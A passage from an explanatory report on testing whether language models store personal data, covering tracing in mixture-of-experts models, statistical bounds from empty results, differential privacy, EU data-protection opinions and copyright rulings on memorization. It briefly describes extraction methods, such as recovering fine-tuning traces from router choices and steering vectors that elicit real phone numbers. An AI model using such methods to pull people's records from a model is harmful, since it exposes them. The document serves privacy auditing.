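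| Lee and colleagues, SAE features for personal data | 8 to 9 billion |
| **Open-weight models** | |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion, 17 billion active |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 400 billion, 13 billion active |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | About 1,000 billion |

The large models in the table use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion weights, or about 3%, for each token.

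In a mixture-of-experts model, the inactive experts still store information. In *Physics of Language Models*, models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their weights at a time, but their capacity was just 1.3 times smaller than that of ordinary models with the same total number of weights. A model's total size is therefore a better guide to how much it might have memorized than the number of weights it uses at a time.

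Tracing is harder in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router chooses which experts process each token. An expert that the router doesn't choose has no activations for that token, and its weights have no gradient. If the English and German prompts for Ada Renner's code use different experts, a trace with the English prompt could miss experts that matter for the German one. Switching off an expert can also make the router choose another, so the inspector needs to record the router's choices in every test.

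The router's choices of experts may reveal something about the training data. Wang (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning leaves recognisable patterns in these choices. An attacker without any of the fine-tuning data can recover the patterns by letting the model write freely and observing the router and the output scores. The usual membership tests failed to identify memorised data associated with these patterns. The patterns show which experts fine-tuning shaped, but knowing this is not enough to recover a customer's code.

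Researchers have trained SAEs on some of the largest models, but not to detect stored personal data. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, with features for reasoning behaviours such as backtracking, and the company used its SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking to steer that model's reasoning. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* uses an SAE on a single intermediate layer. Researchers have also built introspection adapters for Llama 3.3 70B, and activation oracles and natural language autoencoders for Claude models, whose sizes Anthropic does not disclose. None of this work traced one person's record to particular weights.

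### Locations that shift with training

Large models are expensive to map, so an inspector might want to reuse a map after the developer updates the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested how well maps survive fine-tuning in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They traced the components and connections that each task depended on, then repeated the trace at many points during training. To measure the shift, they added up the changes in the causal effect of every connection:

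distance = Σ |effect now − effect before|

Fine-tuning shifted connections substantially even for tasks the models already did well. On a gendered-pronoun task, for example, one model started with an accuracy above 85%, yet fine-tuning replaced many of the important components. Attention components shifted more than MLPs. The distance used to measure these shifts also rises when the same connections become stronger, so a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean that the connections moved.

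The researchers then restricted fine-tuning to 800 components that their trace had identified. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model but no better than training 800 random components. A map that can be made only after a full round of fine-tuning was a much better guide to which components to train.

The old map was slightly more useful for unlearning hazardous biology. Changing the components it located made the model answer 73.6% of the questions wrongly, compared with 71.6% for random components. The model also kept slightly more of its other knowledge, with 45.7% accuracy compared with 44.1%. The researchers attribute such advantages to slower changes in MLPs, which they associate with factual knowledge. A stored customer code might therefore move less than a skill, but they did not test individual records.

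Suppose the company traces Ada Renner's code to twenty neurons in March and fine-tunes the model on new letters in June. If switching off those neurons in July no longer affects the code's probability, the code may now depend on other neurons. The inspector has to check whether the model still gives the code a high probability and, if so, repeat the trace.

A map made from another model may be even less reliable. Chen, Han and Miyao replaced each attention head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how much memorized text the model could still produce. The layers containing the most important heads were similar within a model family but differed between families. Results from a smaller model in the same family could therefore help in choosing which layers to examine first.

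### What developers publish

Developers are in the best position to test large models because they have the weights, the computing power and the training data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* notes that most modern models do not have open training data, so outsiders cannot prompt them with the text that originally preceded a record.

Some developers publish how they filter their data before training. OLMo's developers, for example, used pattern matching to filter and anonymize personal data in Dolma, the model's training collection. But their patterns do not recognize US phone numbers with the country code +1, so the filter could have left such numbers in the data. Knowing how the data was filtered also does not show what the finished model has retained.

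Published tests of memorization can rely on outputs alone, as Google's test of Smart Compose did. Developers' published work on internals has mostly had other aims, such as Anthropic's audits of model behaviour. Google DeepMind presents Gemma Scope 2 as a way to study jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. The team reports in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. A developer could use its access to the model to measure the exposure of planted codes and trace some of them through the network, then publish the results without revealing any customer's data.

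## What an inspection report can support

A regulator or court usually sees the inspector's report and not the model, so the wording of the findings matters. "The model contains personal data" could refer to membership, recall or location, so the inspector should specify which.

### Wording a positive finding

A positive finding should name the record and the version of the model, and state what access the inspector had, what the inspector compared, how large the effect was and which controls it passed. With invented results, it might read:

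> The inspector had the weights of the version released on 3 March. The model gives Ada Renner's real customer code a probability of 53% after the text "The customer code of Ada Renner is". The code ranks first among the 10,000 codes that begin with 59. The same model trained without her letter and invoice gives it 0.01%. When each of 99 other customers' names replaces hers in the sentence, the probability of her code never exceeds 0.02%.

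These results support the claim that the model recalls the code when given this sentence. They don't show that a stranger could extract it, because the inspector used the letter's own wording. A claim about where the model stores the code belongs in a separate finding, with its own controls.

A finding based only on a membership test needs more cautious wording. According to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal told a symposium in October 2026 that such tests can provide evidence that a book was in the training data but cannot definitively prove it, especially when researchers know little about that data.

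The report should also mention the failed attempts. If only one of the inspector's 50 prompts produced the code, a reader needs to know about the other 49 to estimate how easily someone else would find the one that works.

### What an empty result rules out

Suppose the inspector draws 1,000 of the company's 20,000 customers at random and applies the same test to each of their codes. None ranks first among the 10,000 candidates. If p is the share of all customers whose codes would rank first, the chance of drawing 1,000 customers without finding one is about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of an empty sample is the upper bound:

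(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The inspector can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, a limit that can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of records tested. But 0.3% of 20,000 customers is 60 people, and Ada Renner could be one of them if she was not in the sample.

The bound applies only to the kind of record that the inspector sampled, so it doesn't cover employees' phone numbers in the same letters. The risk for some customers can also be higher than the overall bound. If only 50 of the 1,000 customers had codes that appeared in more than ten letters, the bound for such customers is 5.8%, and the model is most likely to have memorized their codes.

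The rate that an empty result allows also depends on the test. The inspector could save work by sampling a few replies per customer instead of ranking the codes. If sampling found only 60 of a separate set of 100 codes known to rank first, an empty result from it would allow a rate of up to 0.5% (0.3%/0.6) for codes that ranking would have found. Both tests could miss a code that appears only after a differently worded prompt or further training.

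Inspectors can report that no code ranked first after this sentence in a random sample of 1,000 customers, so the rate for this test is probably below 0.3%. No number of such results could establish the broader claim that the model contains no customer codes.

### A limit set during training

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal by restricting how it learns. Cebere, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, give the standard definition. A training algorithm A is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible results,

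P(A(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ E) + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result. Developers usually achieve this by capping how much each example can change the weights in a training step, then adding random noise.

For Ada Renner, let E be every result in which an attacker who studies the trained model names her code correctly. Without any record of the code in the training data, the attacker would have to guess, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The definition then limits the attacker's chance when her record is included. If δ is small enough to ignore, the limits are:

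| ε | Code in one training record | Code in two training records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
| 3 | 20 in a million | 403 in a million |
| 8 | 0.3% | No useful limit |

The second column matters because the definition covers one record at a time, and the company's old invoice repeats the code from the letter. For two records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(2ε), which is almost nine million at ε = 8. The company should therefore count everything about one customer as a single record. It also needs a very small δ, because a δ of 0.00001 would by itself allow a success rate ten times that of guessing.

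The 0.3% in the table is an upper limit on the chance that any method, including methods not yet invented, succeeds against a given customer, whereas the 0.3% in the empty result is an upper limit on the share of customers whose codes one particular test would find. However, Cebere and colleagues note that developers seldom use differential privacy in large-scale training because it makes models less useful and would require expensive changes to their systems.

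An audit can only give a lower bound on how much a model leaks. If a developer claims that ε is 1 and an audit shows with high confidence that it is at least 3, the claim is wrong, perhaps because of a programming error. If the audit shows only that ε is at least 0.1, the true value could still be 1 or 10.

Even a lower bound can be too high if the members and non-members differ, for example in date. Cebere and colleagues developed a method that estimates from each text alone how likely it is to be a member, then corrects the audit using that estimate. It needs no retraining or planted records, which would suit an outside auditor, but it works only if the two groups overlap enough. The researchers tested it on an image classifier and a small GPT-2 model, both far smaller than current language models.

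### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information. At the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, considered whether a model's weights qualify as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form. Under the opinion, authorities should decide case by case.

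Some models fail automatically because their purpose is to give out personal data from their training set. If the company built its model to answer questions about customers' codes, no test results could make it anonymous. Any other model must meet two conditions:

- The likelihood that somebody could extract training subjects' personal data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that somebody would obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

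Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, taking into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. That includes the cost and time required, the available technology and any other information an attacker might have.

Internal evidence fits this test well. The EDPB expects authorities to consider direct access to the model, and its definition of extraction includes deducing data from the model itself with little or no querying. A measured probability helps to estimate an attacker's effort. If the model gives each correct digit of Ada Renner's code a probability of 30%, somebody who can only sample replies would need about 3,200 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the full code. If the other nine digits are about equally likely at each step, each has a probability of about 8%, so somebody with the weights could get the code on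 the first attempt by always choosing the most probable digit.

The opinion recognises that authorities may reach different conclusions about a model that anyone can download and one that only employees can use. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for customer data may reduce the risk from queries but do nothing about direct extraction.

An empty result is limited evidence under this test. The EDPB says passing a test against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. A rate below 0.3% also describes customers as a group, while the opinion requires an insignificant likelihood for each person. Differential privacy suits the per-person requirement better, provided ε is small and the protection covers all of a person's records. The opinion lists it among the methods authorities should look for but doesn't treat its presence as conclusive.

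The company also has to document its work. Authorities should look for records of who tested the model, when and how, along with the results and the ratio of training data to weights. If they aren't convinced from the documents that the company took effective measures, they may find that it breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any customer's code.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, any personal data retained in its weights may affect whether anyone can lawfully use the model later. If the developer can instead show that the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data.

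The Hamburg data protection authority took the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper, five months before the opinion. It argued that large language models store no personal data, because their weights represent fragments of words and the relationships between them, not information about identifiable people. On this view, Ada Renner has rights over what a chatbot receives and produces, but cannot demand that the company delete her code from the weights. Training on personal data still has to comply with the law.

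A network that ranks 593027 first after Ada Renner's name, and not after anyone else's, holds information about her. Hamburg's description of the weights is still largely right, since the model's files contain no sentence about her. But the EDPB points out that encoded information can relate to a person when software can recover it, so Hamburg's argument is hard to sustain for a record that passes such a test. The test would not show that the model stores data about every customer.

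The French authority, the CNIL, takes an approach close to the EDPB's. In its 2025 guidance, it asks developers to assess whether their models fall under the GDPR, test them with attacks and document the result. That year it also launched PANAME, a project with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners to develop software for such tests. A common tool would make companies' results easier to compare, but a company could also tune its model to pass the tests.

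### Whether weights contain a copyrighted work

Courts in copyright cases have ruled on whether a network can contain material from its training data. These rulings do not decide what counts as personal data. Copyright protects how an author expresses something, not bare facts, so it would not protect Ada Renner's customer code.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that manages music rights. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found both memorizing song lyrics in a model and showing them to a user to be acts of reproduction. Translated passages of the ruling, published by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), describe the lyrics as "reproducibly fixed" in the weights. The court did not think it needed to decide how memorization works in detail.

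Tracing the lyrics to particular neurons would therefore have added little. Token probabilities are more useful. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that they were "often close to 100%" for the memorized content. An inspector with the weights could strengthen that evidence by comparing these probabilities with those for similar songs written after training, to show how much the model might have guessed.

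Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court's ruling stretched the meaning of reproduction far beyond its intended scope. The case is now pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

An adviser to the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since taken a more permissive view of training. The court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises an opinion that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered on 3 November 2026 in a case between a Hungarian publisher and Google. He thinks an exception for text and data mining generally permits developers to train language models on protected works. The Munich court had applied that exception to preparing the training data but not to the memorization that followed. Szpunar also called the questions about training hypothetical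 in this case and advised the judges not to answer them. His opinion doesn't bind the court, which has yet to rule.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result on a different kind of model. Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the company trained outside the United Kingdom. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Justice Joanna Smith's finding that by the end of training the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works". Getty had not argued that it did. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*, Getty claimed that a model could be an "infringing copy" under British law without containing a copy, because making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright. Smith rejected this argument, holding that an infringing copy must be a copy.

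The finding is therefore weak evidence about neural networks in general. Hintersdorf and colleagues studied images that Stable Diffusion had memorized, which makes it hard to believe that the weights retain none of the training images. If Getty had argued that the model stored particular photographs, an inspector could have tested for them.

Smith allowed Getty to appeal. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that no British court had considered the question before and that the answer could affect software in general as well as AI models. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* says the Court of Appeal was to hear Getty's case in November 2026. If the court accepts Getty's reading of the law, internal evidence of stored images may matter less, because how a developer made the model could be enough.

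American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts will look at what the model does in practice, and find that it contains a copy of a work only if that work is straightforward to extract in its outputs. They base this prediction on current law but consider the result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented developers in some of the cases they discuss.

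Under that approach, finding a faint trace in the activations would probably not be enough. The inspector would also have to show how the trace affects the model's outputs, for example by using the weights to calculate how many attempts a user would need to extract the data. A court would then have to decide how many attempts are too many. The answer could also change while the weights stay the same, if somebody discovered a prompt that makes extraction easy.

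Cooper and James Grimmelmann had earlier proposed a broader test in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). Under that test, a model has memorized a work if a near-exact copy of a substantial part of the work can be reconstructed from the model by any means. Such a model is a copy whether or not it ever shows the work to a user. White-box evidence would count for much more here, but the reconstruction must not depend on an inspector supplying the missing text, so a probe that only recognises a memorized page when given it would not be enough.

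### Who should see the findings

An attacker can use the same methods as an inspector to reveal stored data. A prompt that makes the model output Ada Renner's code works for anyone who can use the model. UniLeak's steering vectors, which make a model generate more real phone numbers, would help anyone who has the weights. The inspector's prompt lists, generated texts and saved activations may contain or reveal personal data, so they need the same protection as the customer file and a deletion date.

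Writing two reports could limit the risk. The regulator's version would list individual records by reference number, and the company would hold the key. A public version would give the sampling method, the number of records tested, the controls and the overall rate, without names or working prompts. Replacing each customer code with a hash, a scrambled version that software can calculate but not directly reverse, would not protect it, because anyone could calculate the hashes of all one million six-digit codes and look for a match.

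How long to withhold a working prompt depends on whether the company can fix the problem. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can take it offline or replace it before publication. If the company has already released the weights, people will keep their copies, and a published prompt could expose Ada Renner indefinitely. The company should tell her in either case. It can issue her a new customer code, but it can't change her date of birth.

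Publishing models from before and after a deletion creates another risk, since someone with both could look for the codes whose probability fell most and so identify the customers who asked the company to forget them. Evidence that a deletion failed is especially sensitive, because an attacker could learn from it which records to look for and that the weights still hold them.

Outsiders can't check the findings if the company keeps too much secret. If it lets one inspector run tests on the company's machines and publishes only a favourable summary, outsiders have to trust both the company and the inspector. The company could give a second inspector the same access and let both inspectors publish their disagreements.
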